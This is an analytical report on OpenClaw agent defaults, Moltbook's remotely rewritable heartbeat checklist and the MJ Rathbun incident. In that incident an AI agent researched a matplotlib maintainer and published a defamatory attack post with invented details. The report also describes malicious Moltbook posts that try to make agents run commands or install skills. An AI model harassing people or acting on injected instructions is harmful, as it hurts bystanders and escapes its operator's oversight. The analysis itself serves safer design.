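The score for decisive style rose by 5.0 points, and 3.4 points of that increase (68%) remained after the original text was restored. About 94% of the loss in thoroughness also remained. An operator who restores an old SOUL.md should therefore check the memory files too.

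The experiment doesn't show that a self-description has a lasting effect of its own. During the memory phase, simulated users kept rewarding speed and confidence, and the agent could store those preferences, so it may have continued to do what it remembered users wanting. To rule this out, Tallam would have needed to test an agent that stored the same preferences but kept the original description throughout. The experiment also used only one model family, and the new description changed the agent's working style without any language about having a soul or becoming someone.

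The Columbia experiment in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* can't show whether default text leads agents to rewrite SOUL.md, because the researchers blocked edits to the file to prevent the kind of drift reported for MJ Rathbun. A better test could use OpenClaw's operating rules from 20 and 21 December 2025, which give similar practical instructions, one version in neutral language and the other in personal language. Researchers could pair each version with a matching SOUL.md, run agents with and without memory, and count how often they edit their files, make mistakes or describe feelings to strangers.

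### What the language is good for

The most practical argument for such text is that it helps keep an agent consistent. An agent that answers on Telegram in the morning and by email at night should sound like the same assistant and remember what it promised. But the November operating rules include instructions for continuity without mentioning home or birth, and a record of decisions and preferences would seem to provide most of the consistency an agent needs. A stable character may also help, though a maintainer can supply one without inviting the agent to rewrite it.

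Being easy to inspect is a stronger argument for storing an agent's identity and memory in files than for giving the agent a self. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* stresses that people can read and edit plain-text identity and memory files and track changes with standard tools. Tallam likewise treats self-description as the easiest part of an agent to check and reverse, but warns that it can look stable while memory changes the agent's behaviour. People also get these benefits only if somebody opens the files.

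That leaves enjoyment, which was Steinberger's stated reason and is a good one for a hobby. Hongkiat's *OpenClaw's Dreaming Feature Helps Your AI Remember Better* calls the Dream Diary the best part of the feature. *SEVEN* goes further and describes a hobbyist agent that writes a morning report in two parts, a factual ledger of the night's processing and a symbolic "dream" about it. Keeping the two apart lets the operator enjoy the dream without mixing it into the record.

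This text is more likely to mislead outsiders. Someone who meets an agent in a group chat or on Moltbook, where some agents write about consciousness, usually can't see its workspace. If the agent writes that it wakes up fresh each day and persists through its files, a reader may think it has discovered this about its own existence, when the default SOUL.md contains almost the same words. Li (2026), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, similarly argues that agents' scheduled wake-ups create an "illusion of sociality". Even careful observers describe agents as if they had mental states. Shapira and colleagues wrote that their agents "believed" and "refused" things, but noted that they meant only observable behaviour and made no claim about internal experience.

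A line that repeats the template is very poor evidence that an AI system has an inner life, though none of this settles whether one could. Anyone studying such statements should first compare them with the default text, including older versions, because an agent set up in July may still have operating rules that mention a birth certificate.

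## How agents come to post in public

A newly installed OpenClaw agent has no account on a public site and no task that involves publishing. It could post if somebody asked, because it can control a browser and run shell commands. But the default operating rules suggest only private chores for its scheduled turns, such as checking for urgent email, upcoming appointments and social media mentions. The installation includes dozens of skills for things like email, calendars and home lighting, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed*, and operators can add others.

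One default permission comes closer to publishing because it lets the agent "commit and push" its own changes (upload them to a remote code repository) without asking. If the operator has connected a public repository, anyone can read the changes.

The best-documented route to regular posting is the skill for Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. An operator who installs it decides once that the agent will join, and the agent then keeps taking part until somebody stops it.

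### One message to join

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Its home page gave operators a sentence to send to their agents, which told the agent to read a file on the site and follow its instructions. In the first week, Willison examined this file in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026) and found commands for downloading the skill, registering an account, and reading and writing posts. After registering, the agent sent its operator a link to claim the account, and the operator confirmed ownership by posting on X.

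Further down, the file contained an instruction to add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist the agent reads at each scheduled wake-up. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server, follow its instructions and record the time. In February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes, which raised the maximum from six visits a day to 48.

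*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical visit, in which the agent checks the feed, may comment on a post and may write one of its own. The agent is not paid for this, but the instructions say that "communities need participation to thrive" and encourage it to "be the friend who shows up."

### A routine the platform can rewrite

Agents fetch Moltbook's checklist again on each visit, so Moltbook can change the routine of every subscribed agent by editing one file. The edit takes effect at the agent's next visit, and the operator doesn't need to install an update or do anything else. OpenClaw's maintainers can't change existing workspaces this way, because their improved templates reach only new ones.

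This also limits the value of checking a skill before installing it. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, warns about skills from public marketplaces because users often submit them. An operator could read the whole Moltbook skill and find it harmless, but the agent would still follow whatever the server supplies next month. Willison hoped that Moltbook's owner would never turn malicious or lose control of the site. If a new checklist included a harmful shell command, OpenClaw's default command settings would let the agent run it without asking for approval, so the main protection would be the model's refusal to run it.

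Moltbook lost control of part of its site within days of launching. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, exposing about 1.5 million agents' access keys. Moltbook took the site offline and reset the keys. Li does not report any tampering with the checklist, but the episode shows how much operators were relying on a site that was a few days old.

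Meta has since bought Moltbook. If the site still supplies the file, any agent that still has the entry in its checklist now gets its routine from Meta, a company its operator may never have chosen to deal with.

### What happened when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. They also recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each major change. They saw a shift after five of the changes, and the table gives one result for each. Each result compares the seven days before the change with the seven days after, except the last, which covers only four days after.

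| Date | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
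| 25 February | A puzzle before each post becomes visible, and looser rules on following others | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with a warning not to post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. Their figures support this less than they first appear to.

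The cryptocurrency "filter" was a sentence in the skill file. After it appeared, cryptocurrency posts in the "general" community fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This means other posts fell by about 79%, so most of the decline in cryptocurrency posts probably had another cause.

New agents were limited to 20 comments and three posts in their first 24 hours, but these limits also match what happened poorly. Comments per new agent fell from about 29 to 0.4, which a limit of 20 cannot by itself explain, while posts averaged 3.6, slightly above the limit of three. The number of new agents nearly tripled between the two periods, and many of the later arrivals may have been scripts that only posted.

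On 31 January, Moltbook also introduced a limit of 100 comments a day. Li found that four accounts wrote 118,199 comments on 5 February, an average of almost 30,000 each. Moltbook's servers were evidently not enforcing the limit on those accounts.

Posting halved after agents received the March checklist, which included an instruction not to post for the sake of it. But posting had more than doubled the week before, so part of the drop could be that surge subsiding. The checklist also included an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. This is weak evidence that turning advice into a step makes agents follow it.

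The examples in the instructions may also have worked as a default. Every sample command for posting named "general" as the destination, and 63% of all posts went there. Nearly two-thirds of the posts in "general" were automated cryptocurrency posts, but without them it would still hold about 38% of the remaining posts on a site with 5,400 communities. An agent that copies the sample command doesn't have to choose a destination, though a general forum would probably be popular anyway.

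Moltbook could settle these questions by giving a new checklist to a randomly chosen half of its agents. Outsiders can only compare one week with the next, and the site's population was changing daily.

### Verification after the first month

By early March 2026, Moltbook had added an email check for owners, who already had to post on X. It had also limited comments and begun requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before their posts became visible. Meta may have changed any of these rules since.

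The puzzle delayed many posts without reducing spam. In the week after it was introduced, the share of posts waiting for verification rose from 29% to 67%, and the share that Moltbook marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The looser rules on following others took effect at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase in spam.

Moltbook's puzzle test can keep out someone typing by hand, but security researchers at 10a Labs (2026) note in *When Agents Talk* that people could get past it by giving the question to a language model, and then post through the site's programming interface. They found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

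### When the agent has to ask

OpenClaw's operating rule on public posts became more permissive during 2026. Steinberger's template of 22 December 2025 told the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, and before doing "anything that leaves the machine." The documentation still had that rule on 8 July 2026. By 12 October, OpenClaw had replaced it with the current version, which lets the agent freely do anything the user asked for, "including sending messages, emails, or posts on their behalf". The agent now has to ask only about public or outbound actions the user did not request.

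The new wording probably came with the September rewrite, which the release notes described as preserving the template's rules. If so, the notes were wrong about this rule. The rewrite also removed a general instruction to ask when in doubt. Workspaces created before the change usually keep the old text.

Suppose the parent with the school emails tells the agent to ask on the town's public forum whether anyone can lend a costume for Thursday's play. The agent writes a post that gives the child's name, the school and the time the play starts.

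- Under the July rule, the agent shows the parent the draft and asks whether to publish it. The parent takes out the child's name and the school.
- Under the current rule, the agent publishes the draft immediately, because the parent asked for a post.

The current template instructs the agent not to share private data with anyone unless the user asks it to. But the parent asked for a public post about the play, and the model has to guess which details that request covers.

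The current rule is better for many ordinary tasks. If the parent says to email the teacher that the child is ill, asking again whether to send the email adds little, and people who get too many such questions stop reading them. But the rule also wrongly treats a request for a post as approval of its wording. A maintainer could address this by letting the agent send requested private messages without asking, but having it show the user the text of anything strangers will be able to read before posting it.

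The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, has a stricter rule in its template instructions for coding agents. The agent may write text for a public channel, but a person must send it. This rule suits software projects, where somebody usually reviews the work, better than it suits personal assistants, which people use mainly because they send things on their own. Apache also says that "a rule nobody follows is worse than no rule at all" and advises projects to delete any rule they will not enforce.

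That advice applies to OpenClaw's old rule, which appears to have done little on Moltbook. The control agent in the Columbia experiment had that rule and still commented all week without approval, because its scheduled checklist required it to comment. Neither the old rule nor the current one specifies how long a request lasts. The current rule makes unapproved commenting easier to defend, because an operator who once said "join Moltbook and take part" has arguably requested every later post.

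### How much of Moltbook was people

In Moltbook's first weeks, posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and the end of humanity attracted worldwide attention. Li tried to find out how many of the agents were acting on their own, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first fourteen days.

The method relies on the heartbeat: an agent that visits on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person will tell it to post at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

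These percentages probably understate how many agents were acting autonomously. An agent may visit every four hours but decide each time whether to post. If it posts on a random half of its visits, its score is about 0.71, which is too high to count as autonomous. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

Moltbook changed its interval on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, which creates a bigger problem. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every 30 minutes for another five would have 30 long gaps and 240 short ones, with an average of 0.89 hours and a standard deviation of 1.10. Its score would be 1.24, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

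Li checked the method mainly against the shutdown after the security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of accounts posting in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, and takes this as confirmation that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by saying that agents on a heartbeat resumed before human operators did. Li also had no set of accounts whose operation was already known to test the method on.

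Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing the opposite way. Among the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their study, 99 posted irregularly, typically with bursts of activity seconds or minutes apart. They conclude that automated scripts ran these accounts. Neither a person typing nor an agent on a half-hourly heartbeat would produce that pattern, so some of the site's busiest accounts may not have been running on OpenClaw's defaults.

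They also take the speed of replies as a sign of automatic responders, since the median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, but ordinary heartbeats could produce replies this fast. If 15,000 agents (roughly the daily number in early February) each visit every half hour at different times, about eight arrive every second.

Li's evidence is stronger for the famous posts than for the population. Of the six viral themes, three started with accounts that the method classified as irregular and none with accounts it classified as autonomous, though two of the original accounts could not be classified. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. This fits the idea that a few people were promoting them, but it is still an inference because the mix of accounts changed too.

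It is also unclear how many people were behind the agents. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all to one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. This finding doesn't rule out bot farms, since one person can open many X accounts, and 98.8% of these accounts had the default profile picture.

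### What agents read there

An agent that posts on Moltbook also reads what others have posted. 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February and found 18.28% of the posts harmful. Most of the harmful posts were classified as "manipulative", the category on which human reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often. The figure for malicious posts, 1.48%, is more reliable because a security expert checked them. These posts were scams or attempts to steal passwords, run commands on an agent's machine or get the agent to install untrustworthy skills.

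If malicious posts were spread evenly, an agent that read 25 posts would have a 31% chance of seeing at least one, and an agent that visited every half hour would almost certainly see some within a day. But spam comes in bursts, so exposure would vary. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimated a much higher rate of malicious content, 7.2% of posts and comments, but they labelled it by its similarity to examples and did not have an expert check each item.

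Ordinary conversation seems to have had less influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in Moltbook only modestly changed what agents wrote, and that they did not adapt in response to feedback from other agents.

### What these studies can say about defaults

Researchers can see an agent's posts and public profile, but not its workspace. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) point out in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md stay on the operator's machine. In their data on 175,021 agents, the public persona descriptions did not help predict which communities an agent would join. This is weak evidence about SOUL.md, because a profile can be a one-line tagline unrelated to the file.

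The population studies can't compare agents that kept OpenClaw's default personality with agents that didn't. They also cover only accounts that joined Moltbook, so they can't show what share of OpenClaw operators let their agents post in public.

Matching a post's wording to a published template may not show where the wording came from. Li traces the phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, to a suggestion in Moltbook's skill file that agents share something they had helped their human with. But OpenClaw's own operating rules also called the operator "your human" at the time, so the phrase could have come from either file, and from agents copying one another.

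The studies are more informative about the platform's instructions, which are public and the same for every subscriber. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive more than two days before the collection ended. Scheduled visits should continue indefinitely, so either most operators stopped their agents within weeks or many of the accounts never ran on a schedule. A better study would recruit operators willing to share their workspace files and their agents' account names, and ask those whose agents had become inactive what they had changed.

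### Telling readers that an agent is posting

Readers on Moltbook are supposed to assume that every poster is an agent, and the difficulty is spotting people. On an ordinary forum or in an email, readers are likely to assume that the writer is a person. Neither the July nor the current version of OpenClaw's operating rules tells the agent to disclose that it is an AI.

Under the July rules, an agent in a group chat was a participant, not its operator's voice or proxy. OpenClaw's current template tells the agent to "participate as yourself by default", but to send or post on the user's behalf when asked. If it does so from the operator's account, readers see a person's name and no sign that an agent was involved. Participating as itself doesn't disclose that it is an agent either, since an operator can give it a human name and both versions include advice on how to "React Like a Human" with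 emoji.

Readers may also want to know who runs an agent, particularly if it has written about them, as the agent MJ Rathbun did on a blog. Moltbook required owners to post on X to show who ran each agent, but 71.1% of the linked X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median follower count was zero.

A disclosure line would be easy to add to the template, but it would reach only new workspaces and would work only if the model followed it. OpenClaw could instead have its messaging tool label everything it sends. The label would appear whatever the model wrote, but not on anything the agent published through a browser or shell command.

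## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its operator later released its personality file, so readers can compare it with OpenClaw's default.

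### From pull request to apology

On 10 February the agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun (2026), opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to replace a function with faster alternatives. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, the first attempt was a script that swapped all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The project's automatic tests failed because the replacement handles some arrays differently, so the agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files. The post is bland and rather humble. It lists lessons, such as testing changes locally first, and gives waiting for a review as the next step.

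Shambaugh closed the request the same day. Shambaugh described the closure as routine on a personal blog, The Shamblog. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code, because its volunteers were struggling with poor submissions from coding agents. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than doing it would have taken. The project later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so it would not have accepted the code from anyone.

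The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions to matplotlib and searched the web for personal information. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice, hypocrisy and fear of competition, and according to Shambaugh it presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post from the closed pull request, where it wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, 2026).

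Another matplotlib developer urged the agent to behave and to read the project's policy on AI. Shambaugh wrote a long, fairly gentle reply that called the post "a wholly inappropriate response". On Wednesday 11 February the agent published an apology that began "I crossed a line", and it kept submitting code to other projects.

The apology did not undo the damage. The Shamblog reports that about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to retract the article.

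### The operator's account

The operator came forward six days after the attack, without giving a name, and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Shamblog reproduces much of the statement. By this account, the operator had told the agent to:

- find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests
- create its own scheduled jobs for checking mentions on GitHub, finding projects and responding to issues
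- set up a website, blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages

When the agent reported a comment from somebody, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only guidance was supposedly "you should act more professional".

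The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator rotated between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the language model as unknown, so nobody can check whether a different model would have declined to write the post.

The operator told Shambaugh, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize" (quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The agent published a last post about its configuration, and its activity on GitHub stopped.

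### Who was behind the post

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. These figures are personal judgements rather than calculations, but Shambaugh set out the evidence for each.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the agent acted autonomously. The Shamblog's activity log shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. The agent's posts have many features typical of AI prose, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering structure and curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else,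 which would be odd behaviour for a troll.

Most of this evidence shows that software did the writing, but much less of it shows that nobody told the software what to write. A single message from the operator in the seventh hour would have left the same traces on GitHub. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepted that somebody could have been directing the agent part of the time, since the attack took up only an hour or two of the 59 hours.

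Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The copy of the personality file on the agent's blog doesn't independently confirm the one the operator released, because the operator could upload to that blog. The two match except for a few missing lines at the end. Shambaugh also argues that an operator who was paying attention would have taken the attack down after the apology, but The Register reported that someone had removed it and could not establish who.

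The agent's own account doesn't help much. In a GitHub comment, it claimed that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident, which fits the operator's story. But it quoted that guidance as "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", and neither phrase appears in the operator's version. It also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

The evidence for **direction by the operator** consists mostly of reasons to doubt the operator's word. The statement is anonymous, the apology is half-hearted, and the operator kept the agent running for six days. The whole account, including the personality file, could be invented. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading. That would have given an operator a motive, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably responsible. One reader of the blog thought the attack differed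 too much in tone from the agent's other posts to be its own work. The post of 10 February is milder, but it is about array shapes, and a model's tone usually changes with its subject.

As evidence for **a person posing as an agent**, Shambaugh cites the lack of precedent and a Tsinghua University estimate that people were behind 54% of activity on Moltbook. The figure appears to come from Li's study of posting times, which probably overstates the human share. A person would also have had to stay awake, or write a script, to keep the activity going for 59 hours. Even a 5% probability for this explanation may be too high.

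The operator probably had better evidence than any of this, because OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session. Those transcripts should contain every message the operator sent before the attack. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub. An operator could edit a transcript before releasing it, but a full set of transcripts covering 59 hours would be hard to fake convincingly.

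Even without the transcripts, the case shows that an OpenClaw agent could research a private individual and publish an attack, whether or not its operator ordered it, and that nothing in the software stopped it. The case doesn't show how often agents do this, because nobody has counted the agents that had code rejected and didn't retaliate. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, told The Register that people who sent in AI-written bug reports often argued back, but Stenberg couldn't recall any of them making personal attacks. Those reports are an imperfect comparison because Stenberg thought they came from people forwarding AI output.

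### The personality file, line by line

The table compares the file in The Shamblog with OpenClaw's default at the time and with the Molty prompt, which OpenClaw's documentation later included as a recipe for a bolder personality.

| MJ Rathbun's file | Closest match | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot." | Default | Nothing |
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Neither | Replaces "You're becoming someone" |
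| Just answer, with no stock openers | Molty prompt | Adds a swear word |
| Have strong opinions and stop hedging | Molty prompt | Keeps the default's joke about a search engine |
| "Don't stand down", push back, don't let anyone "bully or intimidate you" | Neither | |
| Be resourceful, then ask if stuck | Default | More forceful, with a swear word |
| Brevity is mandatory | Molty prompt | Almost nothing |
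| Call things out | Molty prompt | Pronouns |
| Swear when it lands | Molty prompt | Almost nothing |
| Be funny without forcing it | Molty prompt | Almost nothing |
| Champion free speech and the First Amendment | Neither | |
| Don't be an asshole or leak private things; "Everything else is fair game" | Neither | Replaces the default's boundaries, with a rough version of its privacy rule |
| Be a coding agent people would want to use | Default | Rewritten for programming |
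| Wake up fresh, with files as memory | Default | Nothing |
| Tell the user about changes to the file | Default | Nothing |
| "This file is yours to evolve." | Default | Nothing |

Six of the Molty prompt's eight instructions have a close match in the file. A seventh, to delete anything that could appear in an employee handbook, would explain the missing boundaries. The eighth, about being good company at 2am, is absent. Nearly everywhere in the file "you" means the agent, but in the line on calling things out it means the operator: "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so". A model might have produced that sentence by swapping the pronouns in an instruction from its operator.

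This still doesn't establish that the operator used the prompt. The earliest dated copy, the Weibo post that credited it to Steinberger, is from 11 February, the day of the attack. Steinberger's original must be at least slightly older, so the operator could have pasted it in before the attack. The wording could also have entered the file in the six days between the attack and the file's release, or reached the agent through Moltbook, which the operator had connected it to early on. None of the operator's statements quoted by Shambaugh or The Decoder mentions the prompt. If the lines were added after the attack, the agent wrote its post under a milder file than the one that was released.

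The file lacks the default's instructions to be careful with external actions, such as emails, tweets and anything public, and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. It also lacks the instructions not to send half-baked replies, to remember that the agent is not the user's voice in group chats, and to treat its access to someone's life with respect. The one remaining instruction to ask applies only when the agent is stuck, so it would not cover an agent with a finished blog post. The file also includes the line "Everything else is fair game", which a model could interpret as permission.

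The origin of the three additions is in dispute. In a passage quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line had appeared or changed, and blamed "configuration drift" from Moltbook. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake that language models rarely make. In Shambaugh's copy of the file, "Don't stand down" is the only entry with curly apostrophes, which Shambaugh also found in the operator's statement but not in the agent's posts. Copying and pasting can change punctuation, so this is weak evidence, but both lines look more like a person's typing than an agent's edit. So does the "programming God" line, which contains the error "Your a".

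The little evidence available also suggests that rapid self-editing would be unusual. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes another operator's agent that had added a short section of lessons to SOUL.md and left most of the default unchanged. Few of the agents in the *MicroVerse* simulation revised their profiles. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent made some edits and additions, and the operator monitored the result only loosely.

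### What caused the attack

If the operator's account is true, the agent was following instructions when it wrote about the rejection of its pull request. The operator had told it to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub. Those instructions did not call for hostility, but the operator had also told the agent to answer people without asking first, and had either written or failed to notice a file containing an instruction not to stand down. These choices were the most direct causes of the hostile post.

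The personality file probably contributed to the post's tone, but the agent cannot simply have been following it. The post ran to 1,100 words despite the instruction "Brevity is mandatory", and most people would say it also broke the rule against being an asshole, one of only two prohibitions under the heading "The Only Real Rule". If the file was already in place on 10 February, the agent wrote its humble post about failed tests under the same instructions, and the file may have mattered only once somebody turned the agent down.

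OpenClaw's scheduler let the agent notice and answer the rejection with nobody present, although it did so through jobs the operator had asked for, not the default heartbeat. The default SOUL.md invited the agent to rewrite its own character, whether or not this agent did so. Most importantly, the instructions to be careful in public were only text that the operator or the agent could delete, and commands ran without approval by default. Deleting a few sentences from SOUL.md therefore removed all the protection that file gave against a rash public post.

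The operator wrote, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, that the agent ran in "a completely sandboxed VM" with its own accounts, a precaution the default installation lacks. This kept the operator's files and accounts out of the agent's reach, but it did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent attacked him through accounts it was supposed to use. A Hacker News commenter called it a double standard to guard against one's own agent while letting it loose on other people. The operator had reasoned that "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account", but the attack came just after Shambaugh closed the PR.

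In the simple model of retention given earlier, MJ Rathbun belongs with the agents whose operators changed the default, so the case is weak evidence of how an agent with the shipped text behaves. A better template would not have helped here, because the operator had replaced most of it. A setting in code might have helped, unless the operator switched that off too.

### What might have prevented it

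**An unmodified personality file** would have restored the instructions about public actions and removed the lines about being a god and not standing down. The agent would then have had less encouragement to treat the rejection as an insult, but it probably still would have blogged about it. The same file did not keep the control agent in the Columbia experiment from following its checklist, and "you respond, dont ask me" is at least as clear an instruction as the checklist.

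Before the operator released the file, Shambaugh suggested in The Shamblog how the default alone might have led to the attack. An agent that saw itself as a coding specialist could treat a rejection as a threat to its identity and its goal of being helpful, and an indignant post would be a "resourceful, opinionated" response. That is possible, but the released file was much more combative than the one Shambaugh had imagined, so the default is less likely to have been the only cause.

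An approval step enforced by code could have stopped the post, depending on where OpenClaw placed it. The agent published the post through GitHub's command-line tool, which it also used for pull requests and comments, so a check on OpenClaw's messaging tool would have missed it. OpenClaw's existing allowlist would not have helped much either. The operator would have had to allow GitHub's tool for the agent to do any work, and the allowlist would then have let the post through too.

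A more useful check would depend on where the agent's changes go. The agent could change code on its own, but the operator would have to approve changes to the agent's website and comments on other people's projects. The password or key for publishing would have to be kept where the agent's shell could not reach it, or the agent might find a way around the check.

This operator had set up a blog to avoid getting messages, and might have approved everything unread or turned the check off. But the post's title named its target, so even a glance might have revealed the problem. If the operator was asleep or busy, the post would have stayed a draft. The check would also have recorded whether the operator approved the post, which Shambaugh could only give odds on. It would not have stopped the attack if the operator had ordered it.

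The operating rules of November 2026 would probably have made the post easier to justify. If MJ Rathbun's workspace still had the February rule to ask before every public post, the operator's instructions directly contradicted it, and a cautious model might at least have noticed the conflict. The November rule exempts posts that the user has requested, and the operator had asked for frequent posts about the agent's work on GitHub, which included posts like this one. A model could argue that nobody had requested an attack on a named person, but it would have to make that distinction without help from the rule, which treats posts about a stranger's character and posts about array shapes the same way.

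## What happened when other software shipped safer defaults

Software makers have often replaced risky defaults with secure ones, meaning shipped settings that are safe until someone deliberately loosens them. In a few cases, researchers or vendors have measured the effect, usually by counting the exposed systems or successful attacks that remain after the change. Other things tend to change in the same months, so the new default may not explain the whole difference.

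### MongoDB's open databases

Early versions of MongoDB, a database program anyone can download and run, accepted connections on all of a machine's network addresses by default and required no password. If a developer installed one on a rented server without a firewall, anyone on the internet could reach the data. In 2014, version 2.6 changed the packages for the main families of Linux to accept connections only from the same machine by default. Version 3.6 extended this default to other installation methods in late 2017, but passwords remained optional throughout.

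John Matherly, who founded the device search engine Shodan, found about 30,000 databases open without a password in July 2015, and at least 35,000 that December, well over a year after the first change. He suspected that cloud hosts were still offering old versions in their ready-made server images. Around the start of 2017, attackers began deleting the contents of open databases and leaving ransom notes, and researchers counted more than 27,000 victims within about two weeks. In July 2020, more than two years after the second change, ZDNet reported ransom notes on 22,900 databases, about 47% of the MongoDB databases then reachable from the internet.

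These counts can't isolate the effect of the default. MongoDB gained users over the period, which would have increased exposure, but in 2016 it also launched a hosted service with compulsory passwords, which would have reduced it. The counts do show that tens of thousands of databases remained exposed for years after new installations got a safer default. The attackers had also moved on to other open data stores, including Elasticsearch and CouchDB, within weeks of the first wave. That was before version 3.6, so they were looking for more victims rather than reacting to the safer default.

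### Macros in Office files

Macros are small programs inside Word and Excel documents, and criminals relied on them for years to install malware by email. Office used to show a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button, and one click ran the macro. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. To run such a macro, a user would have to open the file's properties and tick a box. The change came as an ordinary update, so it reached people who already had Office.

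The email security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of that fall came before most people had Microsoft's new default of blocking macros. Microsoft introduced the block to preview users in April, withdrew it in early July after complaints, and resumed the rollout later that month. It had also switched off an older kind of Excel macro in January. Some criminals probably changed their methods because they had read the announcements.

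Over the same months, Proofpoint saw campaigns using container files and Windows shortcuts rise by nearly 175%. Criminals used containers partly because Windows tagged the downloaded container as coming from the internet but often not the document inside it, so the block did not apply. The 66% therefore measures a change in how criminals delivered malware, and the number of people infected may have fallen by much less.

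### Storage buckets and factory passwords

In April 2023 Amazon began blocking public access to every new storage bucket, a kind of online folder, unless the customer turned the block off. Buckets created through its website already had the block, so the change mainly affected people who created them with code. Existing buckets kept their settings. The monitoring company Datadog found that 73% of its customers' buckets had the block in 2023 and 79% in 2024, while the share that was public went from 1.5% to 1.48%. This suggests that most of the newly protected buckets would have been private anyway, though both years' figures are from after the change and some buckets are public on purpose because they hold websites. The block also doesn't protect against stolen access keys. In January 2025 the security company Halcyon reported that one group was using stolen keys to encrypt customers' buckets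 for ransom.

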